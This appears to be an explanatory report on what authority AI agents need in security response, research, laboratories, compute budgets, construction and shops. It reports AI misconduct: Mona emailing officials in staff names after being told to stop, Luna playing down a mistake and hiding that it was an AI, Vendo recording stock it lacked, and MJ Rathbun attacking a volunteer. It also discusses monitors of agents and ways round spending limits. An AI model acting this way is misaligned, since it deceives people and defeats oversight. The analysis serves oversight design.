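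Automatic expiry limits the disruption from a false alarm, but if the block on an outside address expires during a real attack, the intruder can reconnect. Staff should therefore get a warning before a block expires. An isolated office laptop can stay isolated until someone checks it, since few people need one overnight.

An attack that spreads to fifty machines would exceed the agent's limit of five laptops. The company could prepare for this with a second rule that allows the agent to disconnect a building, and requires it to wake two people, if five machines there show the same signs of intrusion within ten minutes. A mistaken disconnection would do very little harm in an empty office at night.

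In a hospital, the same rule could be dangerous. Staff can reconnect a patient monitor in a minute, but that does not undo harm to a patient whose alarm did not sound in the meantime. The company therefore has to classify each response by the machine's use as well as by how quickly someone can reconnect it. For a monitor, the safer response might be to block all its network connections except the one to the nurses' station.

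## What must an AI control to direct a research programme?

Research is harder to authorise in advance than defence against an attack, because the result of one experiment often determines which experiment is worth running next. Whoever directs the research has to make many small decisions that nobody could have approved at the start. A company can list a defending agent's responses before an attack because the ways to cut off an intruder are limited.

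Suppose a foundation wants a cheap test for a fungus that attacks wheat, and asks an AI agent to direct a two-year programme. One project trains a model to recognise the disease in phone photos. Another designs a protein that sticks to the fungus, for a paper strip like a home pregnancy test. A third checks the results of the other two on fresh samples. Six powers are involved, and the withholding test gives different answers for them:

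| Power | The AI's role | What people can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | May propose | The programme's goal, and the decision to start or end a project |
| Designing experiments | Must decide | Limits on what an experiment may involve |
| Allocating compute | Must decide, up to a limit | The total, and any share reserved for one purpose |
| Using laboratories | Must decide, among approved procedures | Approval of anything with a new hazard |
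| Hiring or commissioning people | May propose | Contracts and payment |
| Publishing | Need not be involved | The decision to publish |

An agent that cannot design experiments is only assisting a person who directs the research. Not being able to choose the research questions does much less harm, because the foundation already knows what it wants. But the two powers overlap. If the photo model works well, for example, the agent may want to drop the paper strip and move its whole budget to the model. That would change what the programme is for, so the agent should propose it and leave the decision to the foundation.

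### Who sets the direction at AI companies?

The best-documented examples of AI-run research come from companies that use AI to develop AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in September the company reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

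OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of its agents' output. That share could be small even if the agents did most of the planning, because a plan takes far fewer words than a program. How often people intervened is more informative. When agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a person had stepped in at least once in over half of the cases.

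Anthropic's figures sound more dramatic. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The word comes from a scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5. The top four levels are:

| Level | What the AI does | What a person does |
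|---|---|---|
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Does most of the work and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large parts under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and approves the output |
| 5, autonomous | Completes the whole task | Little or nothing |

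A scientist who leads a project usually decides what it is for, but Claude can "lead" a task that a person chose, steered and approved. The 26% therefore mostly measures who carries out the work. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

Anthropic produced the ratings itself from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk. Epoch AI also calls its scale quite subjective.

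METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks checking how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, but was very unsure of that number. Staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assistance, with few fully autonomous contributions so far.

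In informal Slack polls, employees estimated their own gain from the newest model at around 12 times. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the company's. The two figures can both be true, because if AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go only about twice as fast. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, its framing and the level of detail in its questions.

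Outsiders cannot check METR's estimate either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR said Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but says the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

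### Giving an agent the whole question

These company figures don't show what happens when an agent works on a research question alone. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using the questions behind two unpublished papers. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. The researchers who wrote those papers phrased the questions without hinting at promising approaches, helped set the budgets, and later graded the results as they would a conference submission.

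The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. They had six days, $3,000 in credit for running AI models, more credit for GPUs (the processors on which AI models train and run), and full access to a computer and the web. They did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers nevertheless gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

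More authority would probably not have helped, because the agents left more than half of their model credit unspent. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small, hand-picked datasets and abandoned those ideas within ten hours. Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, but a second AI could waive this rule by rating the exploration sufficient. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

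The agents also had an AI reviewer, which accepted no draft in fifteen rounds of revision. It identified many of the problems the human graders later raised, and the agents responded by adding caveats. A person with the authority to end a line of research could have sent them back to the start on the second day, though the experiment did not test that.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems. Newer models may do better.

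Agents have done much better when somebody else defined success. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude agents an unsolved problem in AI safety. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and Claude designed every experiment. Winsome Marketing reports that the agents closed 97% of the gap between a weak model and a strong one, while two researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents used 800 hours in total. Their method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, so they succeeded only at improving a score.

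The foundation should therefore define success for the wheat test. It might require the test to catch at least 90 of every 100 infected leaves and raise no more than 5 false alarms per 100 healthy ones. It should also keep the agent from seeing the leaves used in the final check. Otherwise the agent could choose a method that suits those particular leaves, even without intending to cheat.

### Robots, chemicals and safety approvals

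The photo project needs only computers and pictures, but the paper strip needs somebody to make a protein and test it on real fungus. An AI can design the protein without a laboratory. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports that Claude's designs worked on 14 of 15 targets. Making and testing the proteins requires laboratory equipment, which several research groups have connected to AI systems.

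In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023), Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues connected GPT-4 to a robot that moves small amounts of liquid. The system, called Coscientist, looked up two well-known types of reaction, chose the quantities and wrote the robot's instructions. The researchers filled the plate of chemicals it could use beforehand and carried plates between machines by hand. Coscientist also wrote instructions for a cloud laboratory, which customers operate remotely by sending it code.

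Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that the A-Lab in Berkeley made 41 of 58 target inorganic powders in 17 days, choosing recipes and adjusting them after failures. Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. The lab could run its experiments with little help, but it still needed outside chemists to check what it had made. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes the list of AI discoveries confirmed by experiment as short.

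In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported the largest of these experiments. GPT-5 designed about 36,000 reactions for Ginkgo's cloud laboratory and reduced the cost of a method for making proteins by 40%.

| System | What the AI chose | What people kept |
|---|---|---|
| Coscientist | Quantities, steps and the robot's code | Choosing the chemicals and moving the plates |
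| A-Lab | Recipes and changes after a failure | Choosing the target materials and stocking the ingredients |
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | The mixture in each reaction | Setting the goal, then preparing and loading the materials |

None of these systems needed the power to buy chemicals, because people stocked the laboratory. This also limits the harm an agent can do, since it can only mix the chemicals they supply, though some ordinary chemicals are dangerous in combination.

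The AI model's own caution is less reliable. Boiko and colleagues reported in an early version of their paper that their system offered a route in 4 of 11 cases when they asked it how to make dangerous or illegal substances. So someone other than the agent should decide what is safe to make, and the laboratory should be able to enforce that decision.

In the wheat programme, the agent could order any procedure on a list approved by the laboratory's safety officer, up to $2,000 a week. The laboratory's ordering system would reject any other order. Using a new chemical, or handling live fungus outside a sealed cabinet, would need the officer's approval. Many universities already have biosafety committees that review such work when people propose it. These committees could also review an agent's proposals, although an agent might submit forty in a week.

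### One budget that can also run more AI

Compute, the processing time that AI models use, costs money and can run out. Unlike chemicals, it can also add to the workforce, because an agent with spare GPUs can start more copies of itself or of another model. In mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. The median researcher there used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the heaviest-using tenth each used more than $7,000 a day.

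Suppose the foundation rents 20 GPUs at $2 an hour each, and each GPU can run five copies of the agent. The foundation could give the photo and protein projects 8 GPUs each and the checking project 4, or put all 20 in one pool and let the agent divide them. In the second month, the protein project is waiting for laboratory results and needs only 2 GPUs, the checking project is using its 4, and the photo project has 224 GPU-days of training left.

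| | Quota for each project | One shared pool |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs the photo project can use | 8 | 14 |
| Days to finish its training | 28 | 16 |
| GPUs left idle | 6 | 0 |
| Most the photo project could spend in a week | $2,688 | $6,720 |
| Most copies of the agent it could run | 40 | 100 |
| GPUs guaranteed for checking | 4 | 0 |

The shared pool finishes the training twelve days sooner. But it lets the agent take GPUs away from checking, which rarely looks urgent when another project is going well. A fault in one project, such as an experiment that keeps restarting itself, could also use up the whole pool.

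The foundation can get the same speed by reserving 4 GPUs for checking and sharing the other 16. The photo project still gets 14 GPUs and finishes in 16 days. A separate limit of, say, ten copies of the agent would keep the rest of the GPUs for experiments. The software that assigns GPUs would have to enforce this limit by checking what each job runs. Otherwise, an agent could start copies of itself inside a job labelled "experiment".

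When an organisation restricts one use of shared compute, the compute can also move to other uses. In August OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, so it required Astra to run in more secure environments. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2% in the training work OpenAI analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. The restriction may have made work on Astra safer, but it barely reduced the total amount of training.

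Anyone who withholds one use of compute must therefore decide where the freed GPUs go. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the American think tank IFP, proposes setting risk thresholds for automated AI research. Past a threshold, companies would have incentives to move compute into serving users or making the research safer. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12%. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the company calls these figures conservative, because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally.

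### Paying other people to do the research

The wheat programme needs leaves from hundreds of fields, so somebody has to pay people to collect them. The agent can find collectors, write their instructions and check what they send. The foundation can sign the contracts, as Andon Labs did when it employed the shop staff that Luna chose. The foundation could approve one standard contract in advance, at $15 a leaf for up to 2,000 leaves, so the agent could commit at most $30,000. If the foundation ended the programme, it would still owe the collectors for any leaves they had already gathered.

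Commissioning an outside laboratory is riskier, because it can get around the limits on the agent's own laboratory access. If the foundation's laboratory rejects a procedure, an agent with a budget for outside services could order it from a contractor. The email limits in the Bottleneck Labs experiment failed in a similar way. A procedure should therefore need the safety officer's approval wherever it takes place, and the payment system should reject any laboratory order without that approval.

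An agent could also divide a project among several contractors, perhaps only because small jobs are easier to manage, and leave none of them understanding its purpose. A contractor who doesn't know the purpose is unlikely to notice a danger. Each contract could state what the programme is for, disclose that an AI wrote the instructions, and name someone at the foundation whom the contractor can call.

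The agent should not choose its own reviewers either. Kirgis and colleagues had their agents send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and gave each agent one $60 credit for the paid tool. The most lenient tool recommended accepting early drafts, while the other two were far more critical. Both agents gave the lenient review too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

### Who decides to publish?

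An agent can draft a paper without having the power to release it. Publication is hard to reverse because, although a journal can retract a mistaken claim, nobody can withdraw a dangerous method that others have read. Someone also has to answer for errors. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors says that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work.

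Peer review is a poor replacement for the foundation's own judgement. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which the AI conference NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two committees. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a repeat of the process. An agent that can produce papers cheaply could submit many and wait for one to be accepted. In 2025, three papers by AI Scientist-v2, a system from the Japanese company Sakana, went through anonymous review at a conference workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the researchers withdrew it, as they had agreed to do beforehand.

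### Does approval cancel the gain in speed?

If a person has to approve every experiment, the agent can run experiments no faster than the person approves them. Suppose the agent's photo experiments take two hours each and an approval takes six on average, including nights and meetings. A hundred experiments, run one after another, would take 200 hours without approvals and 800 with them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has already become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of it.

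The foundation can avoid most of the delay by approving plans instead of individual experiments. If each plan covers 20 experiments, 100 experiments need five approvals and take 230 hours. Each plan would specify the data, the maximum cost and the result that would count as success, and the agent could reorder or drop experiments without asking. The third result may show that the plan was a mistake, so the agent should be able to stop early and propose another.

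Delays also matter less when the experiments are slow. Waiting six hours for approval adds about 0.6% to a six-week trial on growing wheat. Even in computer-based research, speed isn't always the limit. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up their best ideas too soon and finished with money left over. Waiting a few hours for someone to ask why they were dropping those ideas would have done little harm.

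Software can do some of the checking quickly. An automatic monitor checks every action by Anthropic's research and engineering agents, usually within seconds. About 30,000 of these agents are running at any one time. In August the monitor blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automatic review, and about 50 of those reach a person. So the agents keep their speed, but people see only about one in 2,000 of the flagged records. The monitors are also designed to catch dangerous behaviour, not to judge whether an experiment is worth running.

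The objection is strongest for cheap computer experiments where each result changes the next step, as in much AI research. Approving a plan doesn't help much if it is out of date within hours. A spending limit between reviews suits this work better. With $300, the agent could run 75 two-hour experiments on one of the foundation's GPUs, and a person would review its findings before adding more money.

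## Can an AI manage construction without signing for it?

An AI agent can do most of the work of managing a building project without the power to sign anything. Building laws already require particular people to sign at several points, and the owner can do most of the other signing herself. She has good reason to, because a mistake that everyone misses may be covered in concrete and become hard to fix.

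Suppose the tea shop has grown, and its owner wants to build a $1 million warehouse in California. She asks an AI agent to manage the project.

| Stage | What the agent can do | Who has to sign or decide |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Draft plans and check them against the building code | A licensed architect or engineer |
| Permit | Fill in the application and answer the city's comments | The owner or contractor makes sworn declarations; the city issues the permit |
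| Tender (inviting bids) | Write the invitation, answer questions and compare bids | Nobody, by law |
| Contract | Negotiate the terms | The contractor needs a state licence; the law does not require a person to accept the bid |
| Site safety | Watch the cameras and report hazards | A "competent person" who inspects trenches every day |
| Change orders (changes to the agreed work) | Price changes and approve small ones | The designer and the city, if the approved plans change |
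| Inspections | Book them and keep the work uncovered until then | The city's inspector |
| Payments | Check the contractor's claims | Nobody, by law |
| Handover | List defects and collect the records | The city certifies that people may use the building |

### Where the law requires a person

California requires a licensed professional to sign the plans for most commercial buildings, but exempts some small buildings, such as wood-framed houses of up to two storeys. An architect who signs plans must have "responsible control" of them during their preparation. The architect could meet that standard by directing an AI agent as it drafts the plans, but not by only stamping its finished drawings.

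No building law requires the owner to accept a bid herself. But she has more reason to sign the acceptance herself than any other document, because the agent could probably commit her to the full $1 million on its own under the 1999 model law that lets software form contracts.

Sweden does not reserve building design for licensed architects, so an agent could draft and submit the plans without a professional's stamp. But for most larger projects, the client must appoint a certified control officer, who is independent of the builder and checks that the work follows the rules. The client must also appoint safety coordinators. The municipality must give permission before work starts and again before anyone uses the building.

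By the withholding test, the agent doesn't need to be able to provide any of these signatures itself. It has to wait for the signers, but it can shorten the wait by sending each of them complete documents early. It should not hold the architect's digital signing key, because it could use the key to submit plans that the architect has never seen.

### How much construction has AI managed?

There is very little public evidence of AI agents running large building projects, and no well-documented case that runs from design to handover. The best evidence covers separate parts of the job. In 2025, officials in Los Angeles began offering software from Archistar, an Australian company, that checks plans for rebuilding burned homes against the building rules. City and county staff still issue the permits. Mining companies have run driverless trucks in Western Australia for more than a decade, but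 on closed sites and along routes that people approve.

Farming is a closer comparison, because somebody has to make decisions for months while other people do the physical work. In a 2018 contest at Wageningen University in the Netherlands, teams used AI to remotely control the heating, light and watering in greenhouses. The best team made more profit from its cucumbers than experienced growers did in a comparison greenhouse. But a greenhouse has one crop and sensors throughout, while a building site has many firms working in a sequence that keeps changing.

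That difference seems to matter for current agents. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Lichtenberg that AI does better in simpler businesses, and that the café and the gift shop are messier than vending machines because they involve contractors and city regulators. Before a conference, his company had an agent called Vendo take requests from about 25 journalists. Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded that it had items it hadn't obtained. It then ordered everything the night before, and the goods arrived just in time. On a building site, a false note that a plumber has finished could lead another crew to close up the wall.

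### A sketch of a street Mona had never seen

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm is a small example of an AI handling real permits. PYMNTS reports that when Mona, the café's AI manager, received the lease, it made a prioritized list of tasks. The critical ones included registering the food business, getting the landlord's approvals and meeting the deadline for a $13,000 deposit. According to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), Mona then secured permits for food handling and outdoor seating. The food paperwork was probably easier, because a café in the EU generally only has to register with the local authority before it opens.

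In Sweden, outdoor seating on public land needs police permission. Mona could apply by itself because the police's online service did not require BankID, the digital identity that Swedes use for many official services and only a person can hold. Mona's application included a sketch it had generated without having seen the street. The police sent the application back for revision but eventually granted the permit.

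Mona had all the authority it needed, and the police's check worked. But it lacked information about the street, which a barista could have photographed and measured in ten minutes. If the service had required BankID, somebody at Andon Labs would have had to log in and might have noticed the problem before the police did.

Mona's emails about an alcohol licence were more serious because it wrote to officials in an employee's name. According to PYMNTS, after being told to stop, it did so again in another colleague's name. Swedish officials have to judge whether the people behind a licence application are suitable, so they need to know whom they are dealing with. Since telling Mona to stop did not work, the company could have its email system label every message Mona sends as coming from an AI agent, and give Mona no way to remove the label. A building owner could do the same for an AI agent's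 messages to the city and contractors.

### What mistakes cost other people

Suppliers, like the police, had to deal with Mona's mistakes. Willison quotes Andon Labs' account that Mona often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change an order. It placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. It also missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to pay for emergency deliveries, one of which arrived at 5 a.m. and brought in a barista on his day off.

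Willison considers it unethical to run experiments that take up the time of people who never agreed to take part, and he wants a person to check outgoing actions that affect others. Suppliers can protect themselves by charging for rushed changes or dropping a troublesome customer, but the police cannot drop an applicant. People also send officials bad drawings, but each one takes them some time to draw, which limits how many they send. An agent can produce another version with almost no effort.

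Suppose a city official needs 45 minutes to review each version of the warehouse application. If the agent fixes one fault at a time and submits eight versions, the official spends six hours on them. The exposure formula leaves out this time, as it leaves out the invoices that AI agents sent to strangers. She could let the agent make one submission and one correction, then require a person to read the city's comments before it tries again.

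The owner can pay tradespeople for the time the agent wastes. If the contract promises $150 for every unnecessary trip and the money comes from the agent's budget for changes, the electrician is paid and the owner can see how often the agent causes such trips.

### Hiring painters by phone

Andon Market, the gift shop, is the clearest case of an AI directing tradespeople. Besides its corporate card, the AI, Luna, had a phone number, email, internet access and a view through the security cameras, according to Blooloop. It found painters on Yelp, sent them an enquiry, gave them instructions over the phone and paid them when they finished. It also found a contractor to build the furniture and set up the shelves. Petersson says in *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* (Pena, 2026) that Luna designed the wall the painters worked on.

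Luna needed little control over money for this. If it had not had the card, somebody at Andon Labs could have paid the painters in a few minutes. Paying at the end also put the risk of default on the painters rather than the shop. The painters had to trust a client they could not meet, although a real company backed it.

The legal side was also easy, because painting, shelving and similar finishing work generally don't need a building permit in California. According to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Andon Labs, not Luna, obtained the permits the shop did need. Petersson explained in SFist (2026) that Luna sometimes struggled with permits and other legal matters. An agent hiring for a larger job would also have to check contractors' licences, which California requires for most jobs of $1,000 or more. Anyone can look them up on the state's website, so the agent needs no special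 access.

Luna's other mistakes would matter more on a building site. SFist reports that it had trouble reproducing the shop's logo, a simple smiley face, consistently. Building plans need consistency because the electrical drawings have to show each wall in the same place as the structural drawings. Luna also failed to schedule staff for three days, and Andon Labs' other founder, Axel Backlund, told Pena that it then wrote messages playing down the mistake. An owner who relies only on the agent's own progress reports may therefore learn of problems too late.

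### Directing a crew without running it

The agent should specify the result, the deadline and the limits, and leave the method to the contractor, who normally decides how to do the work and has the training and insurance for it. For example, it can tell painters what colour a wall should be, but it should not tell a crew how to dig a trench. California courts generally do not hold a client liable when a contractor's employee gets hurt, but they can make an exception if the client kept control over the work and used it in a way that contributed to the injury. Detailed instructions from the agent may therefore make the owner responsible for accidents that would otherwise have been the contractor's.

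US safety rules also require a competent person on site, meaning someone who can recognise hazards and has authority to correct them immediately. An agent watching through cameras can't smell gas or test the soil, so it can't replace this person. Petersson told Lichtenberg that the Stockholm café had passed a Swedish labour inspection, but a café is far safer than a building site.

The agent could still be allowed to stop work. If a crew of ten costs $80 an hour each, a false alarm that stops them for two hours costs $1,600, which is very little compared with the cost of a trench collapse. The competent person should decide when work restarts. A full eight-hour day's stoppage would cost $6,400, so the agent should have to ask before extending a stoppage.

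### Paying in stages

Under staged payment, the owner pays for each part of the building once it is complete. She can also hold back a small share of each payment, called retention, until the contractor fixes the defects at the end. California has capped retention at 5% on most private projects since January 2026.

Suppose the warehouse has ten stages of $100,000 each. For each stage, the owner pays $95,000 and withholds $5,000. The contractor claims that the fifth stage is complete when it is only 40% done, the agent accepts the claim, and the contractor then goes bankrupt.

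*paid: 5 × $95,000 = $475,000*
*work done: 4 × $100,000 + $40,000 = $440,000*

The owner has overpaid by $35,000. If she had paid the whole price in advance, she would have overpaid by $560,000. Finding another contractor to finish the job would cost extra in both cases.

The agent never has to hold this money. It can compare each claim with photos, delivery records and the city's inspection results, then recommend a payment. The bank, following the owner's instructions, pays only the amounts in the schedule and only to the contractor's registered account. A hijacked agent could get the contractor paid too early but could not send the money elsewhere. Paying only the registered account also protects against a common fraud in which someone impersonates the contractor and sends new bank details. Vendo rejected a forged letter on a hotel's letterhead that claimed official approval for a request,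 though it may have refused because of the request itself.

To prevent the $35,000 loss, someone other than the agent or the contractor has to confirm that each stage is complete. On many American projects the architect already does this. City inspections help too, but an inspector who checks that the wiring is safe doesn't check that the contractor has installed the lights the owner ordered.

Withholding payment also gives the agent power over the contractor, who must pay wages every week whether or not the agent has processed a payment claim. California lets unpaid contractors and suppliers record a lien, a legal claim against the property, which can make the building hard to sell or borrow against. An agent could therefore recommend undisputed payments on its own but refer any refusal to the owner.

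### Limits on change orders

Once work has started, an agent influences the project mostly through change orders. The ground turns out to be wetter than expected, or a window is no longer available, and somebody has to decide quickly while the crew waits. If every decision went to the owner, she would be managing the project herself.

She could let the agent approve changes that cost up to $5,000 each and $50,000 in total, and require it to ask before going further. On a $1 million job, the total limit would keep the agent's own commitments to at most 5% of the price. Without it, forty changes of $5,000 could add $200,000, or 20%.

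The first few weeks might look like this:

| Change | Cost | Who approves it | Agent's total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move an office door | $1,800 | Agent | $1,800 |
| Add drainage in wet ground | $4,600 | Agent, once the engineer confirms the plans still work | $6,400 |
| Widen the loading door | $15,000 | Owner | $6,400 |
| Use a cheaper floor finish | Saves $3,000 | Agent | $6,400 |
| Leave out the fire-resistant layer in one wall | Saves $2,000 | Nobody, unless the architect and the city agree | $6,400 |

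Savings do not reduce the agent's total, because otherwise it could cut $40,000 from the quality of the floor and insulation and spend that money on other changes without the owner noticing. The last row shows why a price limit isn't enough. Leaving out fire protection is easy to order and saves money, but it could make the building illegal to use. Any change to the structure, fire safety or approved plans should need the right professional's agreement, whatever it costs.

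An agent or a contractor could also get around the limit by splitting a change into smaller orders. The wider loading door would pass as three $5,000 orders, for the frame, the door and the motor. The software that records changes can reduce this risk by totaling all orders for the same part of the building.

The software can't stop the agent from phoning the site foreman and asking for the wider door. If the contractor builds it in good faith, the owner may have to pay, particularly if she has let the agent give orders that way before. The construction contract should therefore state both limits and make larger changes valid only with her signature. The contractor then has a reason to check before starting, because it might not get paid.

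## Who keeps the reputation and contacts an AI builds up?

A site foreman who has taken sensible orders from a warehouse owner's AI agent for six months will probably follow the next one without checking whether the owner approved it. She never gave the agent this influence, and it isn't on any list of permissions. She can cancel the agent's login in a minute, but the foreman will still remember that its orders made sense.

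An owner decides how much money or access to give an agent and can look up what it has. The agent's reputation and contacts build up as it works, and faster when it works well. An owner who steps in only after mistakes may never think to limit either.

### Trust in the firm, the persona and the model

Suppose the tea shop's agent signs its emails "Robin", and after a year a local potter starts supplying mugs on thirty days' credit. She may trust the shop because it has always paid, or she may trust the Robin persona because it remembers which glazes sold and answers on Sundays. Or she may have got used to the way the underlying model writes and bargains, even if she couldn't name the model. A version of the withholding test can separate these explanations by changing the shop, the persona or the model while keeping the other two the same, then checking whether she still offers credit.

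| What the owner does | If the potter trusts the shop | If she trusts Robin | If she trusts the model's manner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces Robin with a person | Credit continues | Credit may stop | Credit may stop |
| Keeps the name but changes the model | Credit continues | Credit continues unless Robin behaves differently | Credit may stop |
| Sells the shop and takes Robin to a new one | Credit stays with the old shop | Credit may follow Robin | Credit may follow Robin while the model stays the same |

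The owner has the least control over trust in the model, because the company that makes it can change or withdraw it, and other businesses can pay to use the same one.

A persona can survive a change of model or owner. Luna kept its name and its job at Andon Market when it moved to a newer Claude model. Lil Miquela, a computer-generated character with more than two million Instagram followers, kept posting after another company bought the startup that created it. People have largely run Lil Miquela, so it is not an AI agent, but the sale shows that a company can own and sell a persona's audience.

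### Andon Market's artists, suppliers and reporters

Luna has business relationships with local artists. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), the artist Melissa Ayr negotiated directly with Luna over which of her pieces the shop would display and on what terms. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna told a reporter that it also sells other local makers' work on consignment, so the artist normally owns each piece until a customer buys it. Luna also prepares the artists' sales statements, which they need to be accurate because they can't see the shop's sales themselves.

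Andon Labs kept some control over these contacts. Its staff opened Luna's bank and email accounts, according to NBC News, so they should be able to read and answer its email if they retire Luna. Luna also wrote in a post that it couldn't create accounts on sites such as Hacker News, even with permission, so most of its audience should be following it through accounts that Andon Labs knows about.

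Andon Market's home page attributes a quotation to "Luna, Owner", but Luna told Sherwood News that Andon Labs owns the whole business. Luna also said that employees who formed a union would bargain with it, although Andon Labs is their legal employer. An artist who believed the title might not know whom to call if Luna stopped answering.

The home page also advertises the shop's coverage in *The New York Times* and elsewhere, so Luna's fame helps to sell the candles. But Luna's mistakes affect the shop's reputation too. The Sherwood News reporter published an exchange in which Wren, the voice agent that answers the shop's phone, promised to call back, although Luna could only receive calls.

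### When people don't know they are dealing with an AI

Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian newspaper, reports that Luna never began a job interview by saying it was an AI. Luna told applicants only when pressed, for example when they asked it to turn on its camera, and it reportedly behaved similarly towards suppliers.

Disclosing that Luna is an AI matters to applicants for its own sake, but it also affects who keeps the relationship with a supplier. A supplier who believes Luna is a person will expect her colleagues to know her and will hold her responsible for her promises even after she leaves the job. When the supplier learns otherwise, Andon Labs has to repair the trust.

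Since 2019, California has banned bots that mislead people online about being bots in order to sell them something. The ban probably doesn't cover a job interview by phone. The EU's AI Act goes further and requires designers of AI systems that talk to people to make sure those people know they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious.

Some people will respond to an AI that discloses what it is, though a business might fear that disclosure would put them off. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans?* (2025) describes an AI fundraiser that identified itself as AI when it contacted donors for colleges and universities. It helped bring in $2 million across 50 institutions in less than a year. That averages only $40,000 each, and some of those donors would presumably have given anyway.

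### Fundraisers and events in the AI Village

The AI Village is a public experiment that gives AI agents their own computers, internet access and a shared chat room, then sets them goals. In its first month, in 2025, the agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. Tekofsky reports in *Season 1 Recap* that the organisers replaced several models and that only Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed throughout. That model set up the first donation page and a Twitter account that later had more than 400 followers.

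A year later, more capable agents raised only $510. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes this mainly to a smaller human audience. In 2025 visitors could talk to the agents in the chat room, and the people who followed along were the main source of donations. By 2026 the chat was for agents only, and an AI fundraiser was less novel. GPT-5.4 had barely ten followers on Twitter. The two campaigns differed in too many ways for a clean comparison, but they suggest that much of the goodwill depended on the project and its timing, and that a new agent could not simply inherit it.

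Outsiders can also destroy an agent's reputation. OpenAI's o1 was commenting on Reddit to collect points so it could later post about the fundraiser, but Reddit suspended it for being a bot.

The agents made their worst use of contacts when they emailed strangers. Around Christmas 2025, the organisers asked them to perform random acts of kindness, and they sent hundreds of unsolicited emails to well-known programmers. One went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, who was furious, according to It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email*. Willison found that Claude Opus 4.5 had got Pike's address from GitHub's record of a code change. The agents then moved to an opt-in approach. Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) explained in *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders*, a post to other developers, that the agents' human overseer had banned unsolicited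 outreach by the 2026 fundraiser.

### The agent that attacked a volunteer

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a code change to Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the library, rejected it because the project wasn't accepting submissions from AI, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). The Decoder reports that the agent then searched his past contributions and published a post accusing him of acting out of ego and fear of competition. It linked to the post in the discussion of its code and later published an apology.

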